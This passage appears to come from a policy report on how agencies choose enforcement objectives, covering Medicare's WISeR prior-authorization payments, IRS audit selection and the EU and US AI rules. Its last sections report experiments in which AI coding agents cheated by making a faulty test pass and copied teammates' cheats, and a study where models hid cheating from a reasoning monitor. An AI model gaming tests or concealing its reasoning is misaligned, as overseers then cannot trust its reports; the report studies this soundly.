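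The health findings are narrow. Florida hospitals moved these patients from admission to observation rather than sending more of them home, so the result is weak evidence about patients who go without treatment. Some of the savings probably came from Medicare paying less for similar care. Counting return visits also misses pain or a slow recovery at home, and the Florida data don't record deaths. The midnight comparison leaves out planned admissions, which seem to have fallen by more than emergency ones. Shi argues, however, that harm should show up first among emergency patients, who tend to be sicker. A separate check of emergency visits across hospitals found no rise in deaths, though its data are less reliable.

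### Payment for spending averted

Since January 2026, Medicare has also paid companies to prevent spending. The model, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), will run in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. It applies to Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and has rarely required them to get approval in advance.

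The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, listed the services planned for the first year in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). They include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, treatments for incontinence and impotence, and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS left out emergency care and tried to avoid services where a delay could endanger the patient.

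A doctor can ask the company for approval first, or treat the patient and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company may use AI to approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out how a refusal turns into income. In symbols:

payment = B × (1 − d) × s × q

B is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare has recently paid in that area for claims involving the service. The discount d is the share of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors used to deny, s is the company's share of the savings, and q is a multiplier for accuracy and speed. If the doctor treated the patient first, B is the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim.

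The company earns nothing from a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, and CMS takes the payment back if someone wins an appeal over the claim. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. The company pays for each further review but receives only one payment for repeated refusals of the same request within the 120 days. The May 2026 version of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* also exempts doctors and suppliers from review if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% approved.

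### A wrongful refusal, challenged and unchallenged

In an example where all the figures are made up, a patient meets all of Medicare's rules for a treatment with a benchmark of $10,000. The discount is 3%, the company's share is 10% and its multiplier is 1, so a refusal that stands earns the company $970. An automated approval costs the company $5, and each review by a clinician costs it $60.

| What happens | Payment kept | Review costs | Company's net result |
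|---|---|---|---|
| The company approves the request | $0 | $5 | −$5 |
| It refuses, and approves a resubmission within 120 days | $0 | $120 | −$120 |
| It refuses, the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | $0 (CMS takes back $970) | $60 | −$60 |
| It refuses, and nobody challenges the decision | $970 | $60 | $910 |

The safeguards work well when someone challenges a refusal, because the company then ends up worse off than if it had approved the request. But the payment system treats an unchallenged refusal as accepted, as happens with unanswered benefit debts. If more than about 11% of wrongful refusals go unchallenged and doctors successfully resubmit the rest, wrongful refusals earn the company more on average than approvals.

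Appeals are also harder to bring than they appear in the table. Before anyone can appeal, the doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare probably won't pay, provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. A patient who gives up on the treatment has no claim to appeal. The only remedy then is resubmission, which depends on the doctor's willingness to do more paperwork.

Under the guide's definition, it seems the company can still be paid for a refusal if the doctor resubmits after the 120 days and then gets approval. The company would then earn a share of spending that Medicare had only postponed.

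CMS can catch unchallenged errors through its own audits, whose results affect the multiplier. Suppose the company also makes 1,000 correct refusals. If audits cut its multiplier to 0.9, it loses money overall unless it has made at least 112 unchallenged wrongful refusals, ignoring review costs. The audits could therefore strongly deter wrongful refusals, but only if they find the errors and the cut is large enough. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the model.

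The formula leaves out what happens to the patient next. If someone can't get an injection and has surgery instead, Medicare may save nothing, but the company's payment doesn't change. CMS says it may monitor rises in surgery, prescriptions for pain medication and hospital visits. The company also earns nothing when a doctor stops requesting unnecessary treatments, though this kind of deterrence produced most of the savings in Shi's study.

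### The case for WISeR and the objections

CMS cites estimates that about 25% of US health spending is waste, and that Original Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary surgery can also injure patients, so correctly refusing it may protect them as well as the budget. WISeR keeps Medicare's coverage rules the same and changes only how closely someone checks that services meet them.

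Earlier programmes offer some support. After Medicare began requiring prior approval for certain outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatments, its half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. An evaluation of prior approval for routine ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But Medicare's ordinary contractors, which it pays for the cost of their reviews, handle most of this work, so these results are stronger evidence for prior approval than for paying reviewers a share of the savings.

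In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the selected services, and that spending has grown largely because of higher prices, which prior approval doesn't directly affect. CMS has addressed the price by changing how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide.

Critics told Medical Economics (2026) in January that the model could delay necessary care and add to doctors' paperwork. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that by June, doctors and patients were calling the trial "horrendous". Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that WISeR puts up administrative barriers instead of reducing wasteful care. She notes that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating a pledge by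 private insurers to cut back on prior approval.

### What the first year's records show

Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that about 1,000 pages EFF obtained from CMS show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. The number of denials doesn't show what share of requests the companies denied or how many of the denials were wrong.

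Later releases include letters CMS sent between January and March confronting four of the six companies, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for its online portal. Genzeon and Zyter blamed start-up problems and said they had largely fixed them.

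In April, 16 hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The hospitals surveyed dislike the extra work and may overstate the delays, but the CMS letters make long delays plausible.

These delays are weak evidence that the payment formula is distorting decisions. A company earns nothing from an undecided request, and a rushed launch could have caused the same backlogs under a flat fee. The letter to Virtix Health, the company in Washington, is more relevant to the incentive because CMS wrote that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the rules. But the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. To establish that, independent clinicians would have to review a sample of refusals, including unchallenged ones.

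GAO concluded in May that the document launching WISeR effectively transferred authority over some Medicare payment decisions to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In June, Olsen reported that a Republican-led House committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR, and that lawmakers were concerned about delays in care (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Two weeks later, Democrats asked CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

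The Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the model. The House spending bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary funding law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off WISeR's funding.

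## Ways to choose, test and correct an enforcement objective

Agencies can use several methods to find out what an objective does, before or after they adopt it, such as reviewing a random sample of WISeR's refusals. Each method costs money, and some put innocent people through a check.

### Random checks of the cases a model skips

Targeted inspections show how often a model is right about the cases it selects, but not how many violations it misses. Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 firms. Its model selects 500, and inspectors find violations at 200 of them, a hit rate of 40%. The agency then inspects 400 of the other 9,500 firms at random and finds violations at 20, or 5%. At that rate, about 475 of the firms the model skipped have violations, so the targeted inspections found only about 30% of all firms with violations.

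With a sample of 400, the number of missed violations could plausibly be from about 270 to 680. A larger sample would narrow the range, but halving its width takes four times as many visits. The random visits also subjected 380 compliant firms to inspection, and inspectors would probably have found more violations by continuing down the model's list. Random checks are therefore easiest to justify if they place little burden on the people who face them, or if the agency knows very little about the cases it never examines.

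### Raising revenue and measuring error with the same audits

The IRS uses about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, and to build its traditional formula for selecting audits. It doesn't use the results of ordinary audits for either purpose. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure error across all taxpayers. They call this problem "optimize-and-estimate".

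Their method gives risky returns a higher chance of selection while still leaving some of it to a draw. A model first predicts how much tax each return understates, r. The method then converts the prediction into a weight:

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − κ)))

Here κ is the prediction for the last return the agency would audit if it worked down from the highest prediction until its audit budget ran out. The setting α controls how strongly the draw favours high predictions. The method groups returns with similar weights into bins, draws a bin with probability proportional to its average weight, and then draws a return from that bin, with each return equally likely. The agency can also reserve some audits for the highest predictions.

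The agency can correct for having audited risky returns more often by dividing each audit result by p, the return's known chance of selection. A return with a one-in-twenty chance then stands for 20 returns. Suppose 100 risky returns understate tax by an average of $1,000, and 900 safer ones understate it by an average of $100. The agency audits half of the first group and 5% of the second. A simple average of the 95 results would be about $574 per return, but the weighted estimate gives the true figure of $190. The drawback is that a single audit can greatly change the estimate. One safe-looking return with a $10,000 error would add $200,000 to the estimated total, more than the $190,000 understated by all 1,000 returns in this example.

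Henderson and colleagues simulated this using the random audits for 2006 to 2014. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year late. They repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

| Selection method | Tax found over nine years | Bias in estimate of average error | Spread of the estimate | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
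| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Weighted draw, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
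| Weighted draw, set for precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The differences in revenue among the last five rows are within the margin of error, so the weighted draw raised about as much as auditing only the highest predictions. It also had almost no bias. Compared with random selection, it found 3.2 times as much tax when set for precision, but its estimates varied 1.7 times as much.

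In this small test, the weighted draw's typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with about 10% for the model-based estimate in the third row. The case for the weighted draw is that spread shrinks as the number of audits grows, while bias may not. With 15,000 audits a year instead of 600, the weighted draw's spread should fall to about 5%. An agency also can't detect bias in a model-based estimate without a random sample to compare it with. Henderson and colleagues argue that estimates with no guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public uses.

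The simulation drew only on the thorough random audits. Ordinary audits are too narrow to support such an estimate unless the agency makes them deeper and more expensive. The method also doesn't correct a bad objective. An agency that ranked returns by overclaimed credits could use the weighted draw and still audit the wrong people, though it would have better evidence of what it was missing.

### Comparing objectives on the same random sample

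With a random sample, an agency can compare several objectives before it deploys any of them. It trains a model for each candidate target on one part of the sample, then uses each model to select cases from the rest under the same budget. It can then publish whom each model would select, what the checks would find, and how many people with nothing wrong would be checked. If the agency also selects cases using each target's true values (an "oracle"), it can separate the effect of the target from the model's errors.

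Elzayn and colleagues compared targets for EITC audits and found that switching from overclaimed credits to total unpaid tax reversed the racial gap. The comparison required no new audits, but they published it more than 20 years after the IRS introduced the Dependent Database. If an agency had run the comparison first, it could have seen the problem before anyone lost a refund.

Agencies should compare selection methods as well as targets, because two methods with the same objective can select different people for audit. Henderson and colleagues also tried a method that favours returns with uncertain predictions, on the theory that the agency learns more from them. Because the model's errors were larger for people with high incomes, this method selected more of them than ranking by predicted tax did, but it raised no more money.

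The comparison can show that a fairer plan costs little. GAO reasoned that the IRS might be able to add demographic equity to its goals without giving up revenue, because its planning tool produces similar audit plans under different weights. The IRS would have to simulate such a plan to find out.

The quality of a comparison depends on the outcomes in the sample. A city that finds 20 violations in 400 random checks, for example, has too few violations to train a useful model. The results also leave out deterrence and evasion, because the people in the sample haven't yet reacted to the new rule.

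### Putting a price on what the objective omits

An agency that wants its ranking to reflect more than the money it collects can change the value it assigns to each check. Let p now be the chance that a case contains a real error and d the amount owed if it does. Let m be the expected change in later payments, b the burden on someone who did nothing wrong, w the chance of a wrongful finding, and h the harm such a finding does beyond the money itself. The value of a check becomes:

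v = pd + m − (1 − p)b − wh

This formula leaves out money taken from people who don't owe it, because the government's gain equals their loss. An agency's own accounts would usually count that money as revenue.

In this invented example, a tax office chooses between a letter that questions a $2,000 credit and a review of $3,000 in tax on business expenses. Both cost the office the same. The burden on someone with a correct return is $100 for the letter and $500 for the review, and each wrongful finding does $1,000 of further harm.

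| Per check | Letter about a credit | Review of business expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real error | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of a wrongful finding | 20% | 2% |
| Money the office records | $1,400 | $1,260 |
| Money people really owe | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Later payments | $0 | +$600 |
| Burden on people with correct returns | −$50 | −$300 |
| Harm from wrongful findings | −$200 | −$20 |
| Revised value | $750 | $1,480 |

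The letter ranks higher on the office's own records, but the review ranks higher on the revised value. Since the prices are uncertain, the office should also work out what would reverse the order. The review stays ahead unless its burden on an innocent business exceeds about $1,700, or about $700 if later payments turn out to be zero. If the office can't say whether the burden is above or below those figures, it should measure the burden next.

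Researchers have estimated several of these quantities. Boning and colleagues, for example, estimated both the burden of an in-person audit and the later payments it brings in. TIGTA cites a 2002 paper in which Alan Plumley found that audits strongly encourage voluntary compliance and argued that the IRS should consider this effect when allocating them. There is much less evidence on the harm from wrongful findings, and no survey can settle how much weight a government should give that harm. A formula like this can also make an injustice look acceptable, because enough revenue will outweigh any finite cost assigned to a wrongful debt.

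### Limits that the ranking can't override

Constraints deal with that last problem by ruling out some choices regardless of what they would earn. For example, an agency could require evidence for the period in question before issuing a debt. That rule would have stopped Robodebt's income averaging, however large the forecast savings.

Minimum coverage gives every group some chance of a check, so nobody can be sure of escaping one. Henderson and colleagues set a minimum probability for each bin in the weighted draw. This made the population estimates more precise, and many settings still raised large sums. Minimum coverage can reduce the gains much more elsewhere. In the Stanford study of water pollution, minimum coverage and state budgets together removed most of the expected gain.

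A cap on repeat selection protects people whom a model wrongly flags year after year. If a claimant's score is high because a birth record lacks the father's details, the same error can trigger an audit every year until someone corrects the record. An agency could exempt people from targeted checks for two years after a check finds nothing, unless new evidence emerges. Some people would take advantage of the exemption, so everyone exempted should stay in the random draw. The case for a cap rests mostly on this reasoning, since trials of one are hard to find.

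There is better evidence, from the Chilean fish markets, for unpredictable inspection times, but they are harder to staff and do little if penalties are weak. Choosing whom to audit by a weighted random draw helps in a similar way, because even someone who knows the model can't be certain who will be audited.

An agency needs to test any constraint on the cases it actually selects, because both the fairness constraints in the tax simulation and Amsterdam's bias correction failed on those cases.

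### Counting reversals and unanswered letters

After deployment, an agency needs to know how many of its findings were right. Appeals provide some evidence, but the reversal rate depends on who appeals. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 findings, 50 people appeal and 30 win. The agency could report an error rate of 3% by counting all findings, while its critics could report 60% by counting only appeals. To estimate the real rate, the agency could reopen 100 of the 950 unchallenged findings at random. If 20 of them were wrong, the estimated total would be about 220 wrong findings, or 22%.

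The review would take staff time and might require the agency to refund money. It also needs reviewers who don't benefit from the original findings. But reviewing 100 cases is much less work than reopening 62,000, as Michigan had to do after its system had been running for years.

Audits in which the taxpayer never responds need a separate category. IRS officials told GAO that these made up between 25% and 36% of closed Dependent Database audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. GAO asked the IRS to calculate three separate no-change rates. To illustrate with made-up results for 100 audits, 10 confirm the return, 45 prove an error, 30 get no reply and 15 get too little evidence.

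| How the agency calculates the no-change rate | Result |
|---|---|
| All audits, with unanswered and poorly documented ones counted as changes | 10% |
| Leaving out audits with no reply | 14% |
| Leaving out audits with no reply or too little evidence | 18% |

None of these is the true share of correct returns. If everyone who didn't reply had filed correctly, the first rate would be 40% instead of 10%. The agency could narrow that range by telephoning or visiting a random sample of those who didn't reply, though some will be hard to reach for the same reasons they missed the letter. Until it does, a model should treat their cases as unknown rather than proven errors. IRS officials said they planned to test their pilot models with and without such cases.

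### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, control data quality and arrange human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply the list of high-risk uses, and they treat similar enforcement tools quite differently.

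| Targeting system | Treatment under the Act, as the draft interprets it |
|---|---|
| Score that flags benefit applications for a fraud check | High-risk, even if an official investigates and decides |
| Assessment of a person's risk of offending | High-risk, or banned if it relies solely on profiling |
| Crime forecast for places that doesn't profile people | Outside the law enforcement category |
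| Selection of tax returns for non-punitive checks | Outside the law enforcement category |
| Assessment of companies' claims for reimbursement | Outside the benefits category |

The tax exclusion is in the Act's recitals, so it doesn't depend on the draft. The draft also excludes tax remission from the benefits category. Childcare support like the Dutch scheme appears to count as a benefit, but how the Act would treat a refundable tax credit like the EITC is less clear. A tax authority's system could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules while affecting poor families much as a welfare score does. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt might not be covered either.

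For the systems it does cover, the Act goes beyond checks on accuracy or bias by requiring providers to document the objective itself. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, they must state "what the system is designed to optimise for", explain the reasoning behind key design choices, justify their performance metrics, and describe foreseeable unintended outcomes.

The annex covers accuracy in relation to the system's "intended purpose", but it doesn't require a provider to compare targets or show that the chosen one serves the agency's wider purpose. If an agency defines the intended purpose as finding large overpayments, a model that finds them counts as accurate even if it misses everyone who is underpaid. Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13,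 2024*, a legal commentary. This assessment could show whom a target burdens, but it doesn't oblige the authority to choose a different one.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems already in use get longer unless their design changes significantly. For those that public authorities use, the deadline is 2 August 2030, a date also given in *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A welfare score that a city introduces in 2027 could therefore run for about three years before the duties apply.

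The same regulation makes it easier to test for discrimination. It lets agencies that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, even if their systems aren't high-risk. A tax authority could use this data to check whom its model selects. The European Union presents this as an exception with strict safeguards, so a tax authority may run such tests but doesn't have to.

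### US federal rules for high-impact AI

In the United States, the main federal requirements come from M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who oversee them and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't bind state or city agencies such as Michigan's unemployment office.

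The impact assessment has to state the system's purpose and expected benefit and support them with metrics or other analysis. Reviewers can use this to question the objective, but an agency can satisfy the requirement with a proxy such as dollars recovered, and it doesn't have to show what would happen under a different target.

An agency can also argue that the definition doesn't cover scores used to select cases, because a score only starts an investigation and an official makes the real decision. DHS has said much the same about its address scores for immigration arrests. The EU draft rejects this argument for benefits, because a flag alone can delay or suspend a payment.

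Monitoring would be a big change for some agencies. One IRS model has selected corporate returns since March 2021, yet TIGTA reported in 2025 that the division that runs it had no specific data on the results of its audits. Better monitoring could show whether the model still finds errors, but the IRS would have to study separately whether finding those errors improves compliance.

### Who should choose the objective

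These methods cannot settle the political choices behind an enforcement objective, such as how much revenue justifies auditing an honest person or whether a missed benefit matters as much as an overpayment. Even deciding to publish selection rates by race rather than by region reflects a view about which differences matter.

The methods can still improve the choice, because people often disagree about consequences as well as values. A legislator who wants to stop credit errors might reconsider after seeing that the target sends most audits to people who owe relatively little, while another might see the same evidence and keep the target. Either decision would be better informed than one an analyst made by choosing a label.

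IRS managers settle these questions with little guidance when they plan audits of refundable credits. After a 2015 recommendation from GAO, the IRS defined fairness as pursuing people who don't comply, selecting returns by their likelihood of error across all areas, and respecting taxpayers' rights. That definition doesn't mention race and gives managers no way to decide how much revenue to give up for a more even spread of audits.

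Legislatures have the strongest claim to set an agency's purpose and limits, such as which traits it can use and how much it can recover for a small mistake. They are poorly suited to setting numerical weights for every model, so ministers or agency heads could choose the weights, provided they publish the alternatives they rejected and answer to the legislature for the results. Contractors shouldn't choose the weights, especially if they earn a share of the money they recover.

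Elected bodies can also choose bad objectives. Dutch politicians demanded tough enforcement, and the parents who suffered from it were a small minority of voters. Courts therefore need the power to strike down an objective that breaches people's rights, and the people who face the checks should have a say before a system is deployed. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise, and the city ran its pilot despite the council's objections. A veto would protect claimants better, but it would let one affected group overrule an elected government. A more modest rule would require the government to answer objections publicly before going ahead.

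## What carries over to AI agents in government decisions

A scoring model ranks cases, and officials do the rest. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can carry out several steps in a row, such as searching records, writing to someone, reading the reply and recommending a decision. Agencies have only begun to try agents in enforcement, so there are no results comparable to those for tax audits or welfare scores. The available evidence is theory about incentives, much of it older than modern AI, and experiments on how current models behave when the measure of success is wrong.

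### Paying for one task and hoping for another

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, as when universities hope for good teaching but reward research. He encouraged organisations to reward the behaviour they want. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that later writers reduced this advice to incentive pay, as if measuring a behaviour and paying for it were enough to get it.

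Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even with a good measure of output. In a simple version of their model, a worker spends t₁ hours on a task the employer can measure and t₂ on one it can't. The worker earns α for each hour of the measured task, and the cost of effort, C, depends on total hours. The worker chooses the hours that maximise:

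αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour on the unmeasured task takes the worker as much effort and earns nothing, so any α above zero leads the worker to drop that task entirely. If α is zero and the worker is willing to do some work for a fixed wage, they have no reason to favour either task and can split the time as the employer asks. A food inspector on a salary might spend an hour teaching a cook to store meat safely, while one paid per citation would earn less by doing so.

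Developers reward an AI agent for some results in training, and managers choose between versions by some measure. If that measure is cases closed, searching for evidence in the taxpayer's favour does not improve the agent's score. The equivalent of paying a fixed wage would be giving the agent a broad instruction and not scoring its results. That works only if the model already tends to do the job well, much as the theory assumes that a salaried worker will do some work without a bonus.

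### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete objectives. They assume that people value L different things, but the agent's objective covers only some of them. More of anything is better, but it also uses up limited resources. The agent maximizes its objective, which nobody changes in the meantime. They also assume that, for any level of total value u, the possible states of the world worth at least u form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

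Under these assumptions, if at least one thing the objective omits can fall far enough, the agent eventually drives total value below any given level. This holds for every incomplete objective that rises with the things it covers, and for any method of optimising it.

The paper uses a system that recommends online content to illustrate the problem. The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical benefit office that values four things equally. Because the office has limited staff, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The objective given to the office's agent counts only the first two.

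| Stage | Money recovered | Cases closed | Correct findings | Eligible people still claiming | Agent's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first because the office had been neglecting recoveries and closures. Someone evaluating the system at that stage would see both the score and the total rising, and might recommend expanding it. After total value peaks, the score keeps rising while the total falls, and the office ends up worse off than when it started. The loss is small here only because nothing in the example can fall below zero.

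### Do enforcement agencies fit the assumptions?

One concern in NeurIPS's published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Enforcement agencies fit some of the paper's assumptions much better than others. Their objectives do leave things out, such as underpayments in France and later tax payments at the IRS.

Pursuing a measured goal doesn't always come at the expense of the goals left out. It did in Robodebt, where checking fortnightly salary records would have taken staff time away from raising debt demands. But Medicare's auditors deterred a great deal of spending even though they weren't paid for deterrence. At OSHA, ranking workplaces by predicted injuries did almost as well as ranking them by how many injuries an inspection would prevent.

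The theorem assumes unlimited optimisation, and scoring models fit that assumption worst. A score only ranks cases on an existing list, so it can advance its objective no further than a perfect predictor with the same target and budget could. In Australia, officials rather than software changed the standard of evidence to reach the savings forecast. An agent that chooses its own steps is closer to the theorem's optimiser.

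Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a fixed objective based on outcomes becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system finds extreme strategies that its designers never considered. They note that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective, are benign, and their theorems concern far more capable systems than a tax agency would need. They also find that limiting capabilities by the right amount can produce good outcomes. An agency could, for instance, let an AI agent read files but not send letters or change records.

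Agencies also revise their objectives, but slowly. The IRS used one scoring model for EITC audits from 2009 until 2024. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can prevent the collapse by regularly updating the objective to cover what matters most at the time. Their result assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. An agent that cleared a backlog in weeks could affect thousands of people before an inspector general reported on the first cases.

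Their other remedy is to make the agent hold every omitted value constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. An agency could approximate this by capping wrongful findings, but it would have to measure them, and it couldn't cap harms that nobody has thought of.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

It takes experiments, not just theory, to establish whether current models exploit faulty objectives in practice. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this question with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test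 pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

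| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, then a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, then the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from different experiments, but Vaid also showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read in the record that auditors had later overturned the approval. Approval therefore made a large difference, but many agents copied rejected cheats too, perhaps because they could learn a working method from the record.

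The experiments show what happens when a rule conflicts with the measure of success. Enforcement targets can create that conflict, as Australia's savings forecast did. The experiments don't show how often agents cheat at ordinary work, since honest code could never pass every test. All the tasks were also programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

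Punishing an AI model for cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

### The IRS agent that would build a case

The IRS is piloting an AI agent for possible fraud cases (Bracken, 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*). The agent would start work after existing models had flagged a return, so it is separate from the platform the agency is testing to select audits. Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's return integrity work, said the agency wants the agent to read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, "build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision. He said people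 would always make the judgments, and gave no deployment date. The IRS plans to extend the tool to other areas if tests succeed.

The agent could help honest taxpayers, because an IRS audit can hold a refund for months and software that reads letters promptly might shorten the wait. Whether the employee makes the judgment depends on what they see. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a taxpayer sends a lease, a utility bill and a letter from an employer, and the agent summarises them as "address documents provided". An employee who reads only that line might keep the refund on hold, and the taxpayer would never know that the employee hadn't read the employer's letter. The IRS hasn't said whether employees will receive the original pages.

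Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that the IRS was introducing AI agents in its legal office, its appeals office and the service that helps taxpayers resolve disputes with it. Examiners can also use AI to draft document requests and audit reports, which they then review, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. If similar software summarises a case for both the examiner and the appeals officer, both could miss the same document.

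The head of the IRS wants an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of its workforce (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The agency cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, and hiring more than 4,000 people in 2026 barely changed its headcount. TIGTA found that the cuts drove out many experienced employees (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*). New employees might be less likely to notice what a summary leaves out. GAO reports that the group that supports and oversees AI also lost 63 people who had worked on AI.

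In September 2026 TIGTA reported on how the IRS manages the risks of AI. It examined documentation for five uses and found records of testing for only one (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Officials said they had checked the data but hadn't made it a priority to document the checks. Five is a small number, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, but it does prevent outsiders from checking the result. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in some cases the agency had not yet assessed the risks. The IRS agreed to follow the federal requirements and said it would complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact systems already in use.

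The IRS's AI inventory left out several tools that officials said they used to help build criminal cases. GAO found that more than a quarter of the inventory's entries didn't state how the system was supposed to benefit the agency. Without a stated benefit, nobody can compare an AI agent's measure of success with its purpose.

### Errors that an approval rate can't reveal

An agent that builds cases can omit values that matter, just as a score can, and its success is harder to measure. How often employees accept the IRS tool's recommendations would be an obvious but misleading measure, because an employee who relies on the tool's summary will usually agree with it.

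Suppose 10,000 people reply to the agency and 40% of them send proof that their claim is valid. In 5% of those cases, the agent leaves the proof out of its summary and recommends refusal. Employees open the original pages 20% of the time. If there are no other errors, they correct 40 of the 200 mistakes and wrongly refuse 160 valid claims. They still accept the agent's recommendation in 99.6% of all cases, so its performance appears excellent.

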